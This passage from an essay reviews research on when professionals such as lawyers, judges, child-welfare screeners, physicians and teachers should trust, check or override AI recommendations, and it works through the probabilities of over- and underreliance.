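To simulate a model that expresses its uncertainty accurately, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Participants' confidence in these responses was closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they did no better at answering the multiple-choice questions themselves. They could recognize a doubtful answer without knowing the correct one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they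 were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time.

A lawyer or doctor might benefit more from honest wording, since she can often replace a doubtful answer with her own. The study gives only weak evidence on this. Participants who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a subject were not measurably better at judging the models' answers, but few of them were probably experts.

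### Answers that contradict themselves

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants treated contradictions as a warning. One asked whether Tesla introduced its first car before the software company Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006, so the participant checked individual facts over three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. Another participant trusted ChatGPT less after it answered simple questions inconsistently, and rejected its answer.

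To test such reactions on a larger scale, Kim and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight difficult two-choice questions and showed them answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, though participants did not know this. Answers also varied in whether they included an explanation and whether they included links to sources, and each participant saw all eight combinations. The table gives the percentage of answers that participants followed.

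| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The last column is the overreliance rate. It is high partly because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made participants more likely to follow the answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants reached the right answer 37 percent of the time if they opened a source and 24 percent if they did not, but this may be because more careful people were more likely to open sources.

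Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put about half of South Americans in Brazil. Participants followed 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones.

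This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. The contradictions arose naturally in the AI's text, and those three questions may have been easier in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment did not test whether people would also reject a right answer because of a slip in its explanation. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, most studies in this area record whether people relied on an answer but not whether they became suspicious or checked it. Participants who followed a contradictory answer may have missed the contradiction, or noticed it and still thought the answer more likely to be right.

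### When two AIs agree or disagree

Professionals can also compare one AI with another. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied this in two tournaments of quizbowl, a competitive trivia game. The 23 players were experienced, expert competitors in nine teams. Each team chose two AI teammates from a pool of 16 before a round.

In one part of the game, the players first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw the two AIs' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time and their final answers 81.7 percent. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4 percent of the time.

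Gor and colleagues counted an underreliance error when a team kept a wrong answer even though an AI had offered the right one. They counted an overreliance error when a team gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one. The numbers in brackets show how many times each error could have occurred.

| Situation | Underreliance | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 3.9% (998) | 1.7% (666) |
| The two AIs agreed | 0.7% (417) | 0.0% (421) |
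| The two AIs disagreed | 6.2% (581) | 4.5% (245) |
| At least one AI shared the team's first answer | 64.5% (31) | 0.5% (604) |
| Neither AI shared the team's first answer | 2.0% (967) | 12.9% (62) |

Teams rejected correct advice much less often when the two AIs agreed. The most damaging cases were those in which one AI repeated the team's own mistake and the other gave the right answer. This happened only 31 times but accounted for about half of the underreliance errors. In the 21 of these cases where the team had been confident in its mistake, it rejected the right answer 17 times (81 percent).

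The zero for overreliance when the AIs agreed is less impressive than it looks. The 421 cases include all those in which the team and both AIs had the same right answer, so there was no wrong advice to follow. Since neither AI shared the team's right answer in only 62 cases, at least 359 of the 421 must have been of this harmless kind. The text of the paper gives an overreliance rate above 10 percent when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, but the table shows no such errors. The 12.9 percent in the table covers all cases in which neither AI supported a team that was right. (The counts also add up to more decisions than the 1,440 the paper reports, so the rates are approximate.)

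The study also does not prove that agreement caused the difference. The AIs probably agreed more often on easier questions, where the players might have recognized the right answer anyway.

### Is it rational to discount inconsistent answers?

Inconsistent answers are more often wrong, so it makes sense to discount them. Semantic entropy measures how much several generated answers to the same question differ in meaning. Yona and colleagues cite research by Farquhar and others (2024) in which this measure separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task.

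For a simple example with a similar AUC (0.8), suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right on the first try. When the lawyer repeats the questions, it gives the same answer again for 80 percent of those it got right and 20 percent of those it got wrong. The 100 first answers then divide as follows:

| When the lawyer repeats the question | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives the same answer | 60 | 5 | 92% |
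| The model gives a different answer | 15 | 20 | 43% |

The likelihood ratio is 4 for consistency and one quarter for inconsistency. The lawyer started with 75 percent confidence in each answer, so by Bayes' rule her confidence should rise to about 92 percent for the consistent answers and fall to about 43 percent for the inconsistent ones.

Whether she should reject an inconsistent answer depends on how accurate she would be without the model. She should use her own judgment if she would be right 60 percent of the time on such questions, but if she would be right only 30 percent of the time, the model's first answer is still more likely to be correct. The decision also depends on the model's general accuracy. If the model is right 95 percent of the time and inconsistency has the same likelihood ratio, an inconsistent answer still has an 83 percent chance of being right. A fixed rule of rejecting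 inconsistent answers would therefore cause more underreliance as models improve.

In the example, rejecting all 35 inconsistent answers avoids 20 errors but also discards 15 right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a 25 percent error rate that withholds its least confident answers. When the model's confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5 percent meant withholding 52 percent of the right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it still meant withholding about 28 percent.

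### How consistent are current models?

The strongest models are still not fully consistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on single tries, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

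Some drop is inevitable, since a model that errs at random in 3 percent of attempts will get four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The test also exaggerates how often users will see such errors, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one model had already failed. About 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a lawyer who uses AI only for text would probably see fewer errors.

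Results like these make it risky to judge a model by one silly mistake. Kelly and colleagues note that models with breakthrough results in mathematics and science can still fail elementary tasks. A model that miscounts coffee mugs may be excellent at reading contracts, so the lawyer's distrust should be specific to the task, in Lee and See's sense.

### Errors that repeat

Consistency is useful evidence that an answer is right, but not proof. In the example above, 5 of the 65 consistent answers were wrong. If the model learned a false date from its training data, it may repeat that date however often the lawyer asks. A lawyer who counts ten identical answers from one model as ten independent opinions is showing another form of the signal dependence neglect that Agarwal and colleagues found in radiologists.

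The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test got at least one attempt right in every group of questions, so repeating or rephrasing a question had some chance of exposing their errors. Other tests have found errors that persist. *BrainBench* (2026) tested eight models from the Claude and GPT families on 100 commonsense questions, and for three of the questions, no model gave a correct answer in any run. Repeating one of those questions, or asking another model from the test, would not have given the user a right answer to compare with the wrong one.

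Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right the more their errors overlap. Suppose each model is right on 75 percent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both will be right 56.25 percent of the time and both wrong 6.25 percent of the time, so an answer they agree on has a 90 percent chance of being right. If they always make the same errors, they will always agree, and the chance stays at 75 percent. Real pairs of models probably fall somewhere in between, and a user can seldom tell where. The same uncertainty applies when an AI agrees with a professional. The quizbowl teams may have found one AI's support so persuasive because it looked like independent confirmation, even though the same clue could have misled both the team and the AI.

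### When a challenge changes the answer

A professional who doubts an answer may tell the AI it is wrong and see whether the answer changes. GPT-4 defended its original answers in the study of management consultants, but Kim and colleagues cite many studies in which models changed their answers after a challenge.

A model's reversal is good evidence that its first answer was wrong only if the model abandons wrong answers much more often than right ones. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and a lawyer challenges every answer. The model abandons 20 of its 25 wrong answers and 30 of its 75 right ones. It is twice as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one, yet 30 of the 50 answers it abandons were right, so a lawyer who treats every reversal as a correction will be wrong 60 percent of the time. The 50 answers that the model keeps are more reliable, since 45 of them are right.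 The real rates will vary with the model and the wording of the challenge.

Questioning an AI can also increase a user's confidence without improving the result. Kim and colleagues had their 16 ChatGPT users retry the same questions with follow-up prompts, which could include telling ChatGPT it was wrong. The users kept their original final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some became more confident because ChatGPT repeated its answer, and others because they received more information or checked a source.

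Asking again in a new conversation, without mentioning any doubt, should give the lawyer a cleaner test of how much the model's answer varies without the influence of her objection.

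## Are professionals right to override the AI?

After a professional has checked an AI's recommendation as far as she can, overriding it improves the decision when she has information the AI lacks and gives that information the right weight. For example, a caseworker may know that a violent father has moved abroad, which the AI's records do not show, but she can still make the wrong decision if she overestimates how much safer this makes the child.

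How strong her evidence has to be depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose the AI is right in 80 percent of yes-or-no cases, so the odds that it is right are 4. By Bayes' rule, a warning sign justifies an override only if it is more than four times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the sign has to be more than 19 times as common. (This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If an unnecessary visit does much less harm than leaving a child in danger, a caseworker can reasonably order a visit on weaker evidence.)

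Atanassova, Khan and Khan (2026), in *When Should Your Team Override AI?*, propose that managers track the override rate, which is the share of AI recommendations that a team reverses, and override accuracy, which is the share of those reversals that are correct. In yes-or-no decisions where both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overriding helps overall if override accuracy is above 50 percent. Override accuracy is hard to measure outside a laboratory, and researchers have mostly had to wait for unusual circumstances that allow it.

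### Child-welfare screeners and miscalculated scores

Allegheny County created such circumstances by accident. After it introduced its screening tool in August 2016, a software fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool calculated some families' scores from incomplete histories. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores call screeners saw with the scores the tool should have shown, which the researchers recalculated later. The analysis covers 11,802 reports on which the screeners had a free choice.

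The screeners did use the tool. They still sent about 45 percent of reports for investigation, but they chose different ones. Some families' correct scores were high enough that a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Screeners investigated 58 percent of these families before they had the tool and 71 percent after.

Screeners also went against many of the wrong scores. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 percent of the others. When the fault hid a high-risk warning, they investigated about as often as when the warning appeared, even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

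They were worse at catching scores that were too high. Below the top range, overestimates had little effect on their decisions. They investigated 57 percent of the families for whom the tool wrongly displayed the high-risk warning, compared with 66 percent of all families with the warning.

The screeners could correct the tool because they had information it lacked. They heard the call, and they could open the county's records, where the family's true history still appeared. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The researchers do not settle whether screeners who have used the tool since they started the job will read the records as carefully.

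A "correct" score in this study is the score the tool would have given with the right inputs. The screeners therefore made up for missing data, but the study cannot show whether they could improve on the tool when it worked properly. It also does not show that they noticed the errors, because a screener who ignored the score for an obviously high-risk family would have made the same decision as one who saw that the score was wrong.

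The results of the investigations provide a partial check. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15 percent of the others. There is no such figure for the families whom screeners decided not to investigate, because no social worker visited them.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

In many jobs, the decision on a case determines whether its outcome, or label, is ever recorded. This is called the selective labels problem. If a loan officer overrides an AI's rejection and grants the loan, the bank will learn whether the customer repays, but if she overrides an approval and refuses the loan, it won't. No one can then check whether the second kind of override was correct, and she can't learn from it.

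Bail decisions have the same gap. An American bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A judge who releases someone against an algorithm's advice may find out that the person missed a court date or committed a crime. But if the judge jails someone the algorithm advised releasing, that person can do neither, so the judge never learns whether the advice was right.

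Researchers cannot simply leave the jailed defendants out. If judges tend to jail the more dangerous ones among people with the same risk score, those they release will behave better than the whole group would have. The algorithm's advice to release everyone with that score will then look safer than it was.

Guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released hardly helps. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) calculated what share of judges in one large American city did worse than the city's algorithm. The share could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent under the two extreme assumptions, that all the jailed defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly.

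They got a much narrower answer by using the way the court assigned cases. Judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random, and judges on comparable shifts saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so their cases show how nearly all low-scoring defendants behave after release.

In a simplified example of the method with invented numbers, one judge releases 80 percent of defendants whose risk score is below some cutoff, and 12 percent of those released miss court or are arrested again. A more lenient judge releases 90 percent, and 14 percent of those released miss court or are arrested again. Extending this trend in a straight line to a judge who releases 100 percent gives 16 percent. This is the estimated rate if the city followed the score alone, releasing everyone below the cutoff and jailing everyone above it.

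The last step is to compare this policy with judges who release the same share of all defendants. The shares must match because a strict judge will see less misconduct than the algorithm simply by releasing fewer people. At equal release rates, any difference in misconduct comes from whom the judge chooses to release.

### Bail judges

Angelova and colleagues applied the method to 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended jail only for defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, which was about 16 percent of cases. The judges saw the scores, the recommendation, and information the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges and notes from a pretrial officer.

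Judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to jail. Their choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, above what it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

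The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They resembled their colleagues in age, political affiliation and experience, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Override rates therefore would not have distinguished the best judges from the worst.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the first. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so the additional information must have helped them. The weaker judges did worse than theirs and would have improved by ignoring that information.

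The weaker judges gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, jailing many more low-risk defendants with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, they attached far more importance than the better judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

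These results depend on extending the trend line correctly, although several other ways of drawing it gave similar results. They also depend on judges having jailed people only because of the risk of misconduct. A judge who had other reasons would seem worse at predicting misconduct than she was. The law in this city does not allow other reasons, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes or only missed court dates.

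The city would struggle to let only the best judges override the algorithm and make the rest follow it, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the 10 percent reliably. Putting pressure on all judges may not work either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection followed recommendations to jail high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

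### Hiring managers and doctors

Employers face the selective labels problem too, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) worked around this by comparing managers at 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work at different times across 131 locations. The test recommended some applicants over others, and managers could overrule it.

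Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who overruled the test more often ended up with worse workers than managers with similar applicants. This would be expected if the managers were acting on bias or poor judgment. If they had noticed something real about the applicants, their workers should have been better. Introducing the test had lengthened the average time that new workers stayed in the job by about 15 percent, and the managers who made the most exceptions lost some of that gain.

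Length of employment is an imperfect measure of a good hire. A manager might knowingly choose a brilliant student who will leave after a summer. But in low-skilled service jobs with high turnover, staying is much of what the employer wants.

For doctors, the closest evidence concerns medical guidelines. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Abaluck and others (2021) on patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Differences in how patients respond to treatment did not measurably justify most departures from the guidelines, and many physicians' decisions were no better than random. By contrast, Finkelstein and others (2022) found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Physicians presumably want the best for their own families, so laziness is an unlikely explanation, but they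 can sincerely believe an exception will help and still be wrong. Doctors can also read the reasons for a guideline, which they cannot do with an opaque AI.

Overrides can also be mostly correct and still allow serious harm. Suppose prescribing software warns a doctor about 100 prescriptions, five of which would seriously harm the patient. If she dismisses every alert, 95 percent of her overrides are correct, but all five harmful prescriptions go through. Whether she should examine each alert depends on how bad the five would be and how much of her day the other 95 would take. Her record looks good if every mistake counts equally, so hospitals need to weigh overrides by the harm they do.

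The screeners probably differed from the judges and managers because they faced a different kind of error. The screeners' tool was broken, and the facts it had missed were in the county's own records. The judges and managers had tools that worked as intended, and many of them added impressions that predicted little. Professionals therefore have the strongest case for overriding an AI when they can name a specific fact that it did not have and that would have changed its output. But the studies also use different standards. The researchers compared the screeners with a repaired version of the tool and the judges with what defendants went on to do, so nobody knows how the screeners would score on the test that most of the judges failed.

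### Should a physician defer to an AI she cannot check?

Averages over thousands of cases do not settle what a doctor should do for a particular patient. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses a hypothetical 75-year-old with sudden shortness of breath and a small blood clot in the lung. Untreated lung clots can kill, but the blood thinners usually used to treat them can cause dangerous bleeding. This patient has bled before and has kidney disease, and research on treating clots this small is mixed. A well-tested AI that performs about as well as physicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr. Parker, would prefer to give none and monitor the patient closely.

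Some philosophers think physicians should generally defer to AI. Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue that a doctor who takes seriously her duty to follow the evidence will align her verdict with that of a more accurate AI. The argument is strongest when she cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, since always following the more accurate party is then her best policy. Grote and Berens (2020) argue for deference even when the doctor and the AI are equally confident, because the AI has probably learned from several experts' opinions.

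Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims of superior accuracy are often inflated, and that the physician has evidence of her own. In their example, the patient looks stable and is afraid of blood thinners after a bad experience. They also point out that accuracy is a poor measure of a treatment recommendation. Whether the patient has a clot is a question of fact, but whether to risk a bleed to prevent a worse clot depends partly on which risk the patient would rather take.

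The reply is stronger for treatment than for diagnosis. Most of the bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, and using it made their decisions worse. A physician who cites her clinical experience needs a reason to think she resembles the best 10 percent of judges.

The opposing view is that physicians must remain free to overrule an AI, especially if they can't verify its output. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output. The best argument for this freedom is that a physician has to answer to her patient. If Dr. Parker prescribes a drug that causes a bleed, she should be able to explain why she thought it was worth the risk, and she can't if her only reason is a recommendation she didn't understand. The freedom to overrule also protects patients when a system breaks down, as Allegheny's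 did.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that evidence of an AI's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its output even if she cannot see how the AI reached it. Pozzi and colleagues add that rules on overruling an AI rarely specify when doing so is appropriate, so a doctor who simply dislikes algorithms may reject a reliable one. As an example from outside medicine, they cite a 2015 rollercoaster crash at the British theme park Alton Towers, which seriously injured five people after staff overruled a computerized safety system. They found hardly any research on patients harmed because a doctor overruled an AI that was right.

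These two views conflict less than they appear to. The law can give Dr. Parker the last word, and she can still decide to follow the AI in nearly every diagnosis. The views differ on what she should do when she strongly feels that the AI is wrong but cannot say why. Bjerring and Busch accept that practical know-how may sometimes excuse her, but they expect her to justify the exception. Pozzi and colleagues object that this treats experience as an inferior kind of knowledge. A hospital could make some progress by recording such feelings before the outcome is known and, in cases where it becomes known, checking how often they were right.

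Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a compromise in which a second doctor must give an opinion whenever a doctor and an AI disagree over a diagnosis. The two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility. But waiting for a second opinion could delay urgent treatment, such as for a clot in the lung, and the second doctor might disagree with both the first doctor and the AI. She may also share the first doctor's biases, in which case her agreement adds little.

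Pozzi and colleagues reject treating either party as an authority whose word replaces all other evidence. They think Dr. Parker should treat the AI's output as one more piece of evidence. She might then settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither side had suggested at first. This is sensible advice for someone who can weigh evidence well, and it resembles what Bayes' rule prescribes. But the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were free to do this, and on average the AI's output did not make them more accurate. Many decisions also have no middle option, such as whether to operate.

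### What a wrong override costs

The argument for deference gets stronger as AI improves. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses cases step by step by asking questions and ordering tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians who could use textbooks and the internet correctly diagnosed 36 percent, and those who could not got 22 percent right. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

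The gap is sometimes narrower. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another study of emergency cases, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right 67 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for physicians.

The table uses these scores to estimate what would happen in every 100 cases if a physician overrode the AI whenever the two disagreed. It assumes that the AI's errors and the physician's are independent. The second row is a hypothetical comparison that keeps the physicians' score on the very hard cases but gives them a weaker AI.

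| Cases | AI right | Physician right | Only the AI right | Only the physician right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases, MAI-DxO | 83 | 36 | 53 | 6 |
| Very hard cases, invented weaker AI | 50 | 36 | 32 | 18 |
| Emergency cases, MAI-DxO | 80 | 47 | 42 | 9 |
| Emergency cases, OpenAI model | 67 | 55 | 30 | 18 |

A physician who always overrides the weaker AI loses 32 correct diagnoses per 100 patients and gains 18, so 14 more patients get a wrong diagnosis. A physician of the same skill who always overrides MAI-DxO loses 53 and gains 6, so 47 more patients get a wrong diagnosis.

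She also needs much better evidence to override a stronger AI. To justify overriding the weaker AI, a warning sign would have to be about twice as common in cases where only she is right as in cases where only the AI is right. With MAI-DxO, it would have to be about nine times as common. The independence assumption affects this figure but not the direction of the result. The system got 17 of every 100 cases wrong, and even if physicians had been right in all 17, only the system would have been right in 64 others.

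The very hard cases make overriding the AI look worse than it would be on an ordinary working day, because few patients have such unusual diseases. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) indicates that the physicians were also generalists working alone. A hospital would normally call in specialists for such patients. Above all, the cases were simulated, so the physicians could not see or examine anyone and lacked some of the information that might justify an override. The study also did not measure whether any patient would have been better off.

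Microsoft plans to test the system on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. If the researchers also establish the true diagnoses, they could count how often only the physician is right, which the published accuracy scores do not show.

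## Does skepticism protect people from AI errors?

A physician who overrode MAI-DxO at every disagreement would never adopt one of its mistakes, but her overrides would cause far more misdiagnoses than they prevented. Most skeptical professionals accept some outputs and reject others, so how well their skepticism protects them depends on which ones they reject.

### Three users of one AI

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, each with several possible answers, and gets 80 right. Three people use it. Anyone who rejects an output works out her own answer, which is right 60 percent of the time whether or not the AI was right.

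The first user accepts all 100 of the AI's outputs and makes 80 right decisions. The second distrusts the AI and rejects half of its outputs, but she can't tell which ones are wrong, so her choices are effectively random. She accepts 40 right outputs and 10 wrong ones, then gets 30 of the other 50 questions right on her own, for a total of 70 right decisions. The third user can often spot an error. She accepts 72 of the 80 right outputs and 4 of the 20 wrong ones, then gets about 14 of the remaining 24 questions right on her own, for a total of about 86.

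| User | Right decisions | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects half at random | 70 | 50% | 50% |
| Spots most errors | 86 | 20% | 10% |

The second user's overreliance rate is half the first user's, but she makes ten more mistakes. She also rejects twice as many outputs as the third user but accepts more wrong ones.

A user who rejects an output has a 60 percent chance of finding the right answer herself. On average, rejecting 100 wrong outputs therefore adds 60 right decisions, while rejecting 100 right outputs loses 40. Rejections help overall only if more than 40 percent of the rejected outputs are wrong. That share is 20 percent for the second user and 67 percent for the third, so rejecting outputs hurts the second user's decisions and improves the third's.

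More distrust would not necessarily help the third user either. Signal detection theory separates how well people can detect something from how readily they report it. Under its standard model, if she became suspicious enough to reject 19 of the 20 wrong outputs, without getting better at telling them from right ones, she would also reject about 25 of the 80 right outputs. Her right decisions would fall from 86 to about 81. The change could still be worthwhile if the AI's mistakes were much more harmful than her own.

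### Teachers who doubted AI grading

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found a group of professionals who expressed doubts about AI but deferred to it anyway. The researchers asked 1,339 Greek teachers to each review one piece of student work in their own subject. The teachers saw a list marking each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, next to a proposed grade of 5 out of 10.

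The proposed grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers also randomly attributed the proposed grade to either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own grades.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, the grades teachers gave were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. They removed slightly more than half of the three-point error in the first case and slightly less than half in the second. Goulas and colleagues report that, after adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label made the remaining error 22 percent larger. The unadjusted averages differ by only about 14 percent.

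When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no measurable difference. This estimate is much less precise than the one for harsh grades, so the effect could be just as large. However, in an analysis of all the teachers together, the effect did depend on whether the grade was too harsh or too generous. Teachers corrected generous grades less than harsh ones, whoever had proposed them.

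The same teachers were lukewarm about AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged about 0 on whether AI can grade fairly, −1.0 on their willingness to let it grade, and −1.3 on whether that would be ethical. They also rated the AI grader as less able than the human grader. In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou concluded that "Distrust didn’t make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way."

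Teachers as a group were doubtful and also deferred, but these averages don't show whether the doubtful teachers were the ones who deferred. The AI label had the clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between these groups and the rest are uncertain.

The teachers' comments suggest another reason why people can doubt an AI and still defer to it. Of the teachers who voiced reservations, three in four raised moral concerns, mostly that an AI cannot take account of a student's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. A teacher can object to AI grading on those grounds but still assume that the AI has added up the marks correctly, and so miss an error in the total.

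Goulas and colleagues propose a different explanation, that teachers took a harsh AI to be a competent one. In their statistical analysis, the teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for more than half of the label's effect. But this explanation fits poorly with their finding that teachers rated even a harsh AI as less able than a colleague. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading the work, so their decisions may have influenced the ratings.

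A teacher could work out the fair grade in seconds by counting the correct answers, so none of this was due to an unverifiable output. Real grading is harder to check, and Goulas and colleagues expect that ambiguity and time pressure could make teachers either defer more or think more independently. The participants also had little at stake, since no student would receive the grade.

### Poorly rated advice that still misled

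Radiologists had shown a similar split five years earlier. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, and each participant got six that were right and two that were wrong. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

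The radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI. But their diagnoses were about as accurate under either label, and the label made no measurable difference to how much wrong advice hurt their accuracy. The other physicians, who had less training in reading X-rays, did not rate the AI's advice significantly lower, and the label did not significantly affect their accuracy either.

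About 28 percent of the radiologists misdiagnosed both of the patients for whom they had wrong advice, and another 28 percent diagnosed both correctly. Gaube and colleagues call the first group susceptible and the second critical. However, if every radiologist had an even chance of diagnosing each of these patients correctly, each group would still include about 25 percent of the radiologists. Two cases per person are too few to show that some radiologists are consistently better than others at resisting bad advice.

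The participants were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so some of them probably had doubts they did not act on.

The Danish physicians, by contrast, did give the AI less weight than the dipstick. One difference is that they had already committed to an estimate when they saw the result, while the participants in Gaube and colleagues' experiment saw the advice together with the X-ray, and the Greek teachers saw the proposed grade together with the student's work. A professional who has not yet formed a view has no answer to defend against the AI's, whatever she thinks of AI in general. This cannot fully explain the difference, because most of the radiologists who read the Stanford X-rays had no earlier answer to defend either, and on average that group gave the AI little weight.

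### Physicians and a false classification

Professionals might correct a bad tool once they see its results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with physicians. In the first, 105 physicians each decided whether to give a drug still under development to each of 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had labeled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians saw only this label before each decision, and immediately afterward they learned whether the patient had recovered.

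The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. Yet the physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the "high" patients and 56 percent of the "low" ones. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their ratings averaged 70 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones.

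The physicians' treatment decisions helped hide the AI's error. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low" patients, because more of the "high" patients got the drug. A physician who compares recoveries by label will conclude that the AI was right. To discover the error, she has to compare treated "high" patients with treated "low" patients.

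In the second experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so its true effectiveness was 0 for both "high" and "low" patients. The 118 participating physicians gave it to 78 percent of the "high" patients and 37 percent of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "high" group and 47 for the "low" group. To recognize that the drug didn't work, a physician had to notice how many patients recovered without it, but the typical participant left only six or seven of the "high" patients untreated.

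Some of this trust was reasonable. The researchers did not mention whether anyone had tested the AI, and Vinas and colleagues think participants probably assumed that someone had. The evidence against the labels was also weaker than it seems. The typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones, and with groups that small, chance could hide a real difference of up to about 28 percentage points in recovery rates. Trust is harder to justify in the second experiment, where the 60 patients taken together were enough to rule out a benefit of more than about 23 points.

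In their first experiment, Vinas and colleagues measured physicians' general attitudes to AI and asked them how reliable this particular AI had been. They had expected physicians with a higher opinion of AI to follow the labels more closely, but neither measure predicted how much the labels affected treatment. With 105 participants, they could have missed a modest relationship, but they found no sign that the more skeptical physicians were much better protected.

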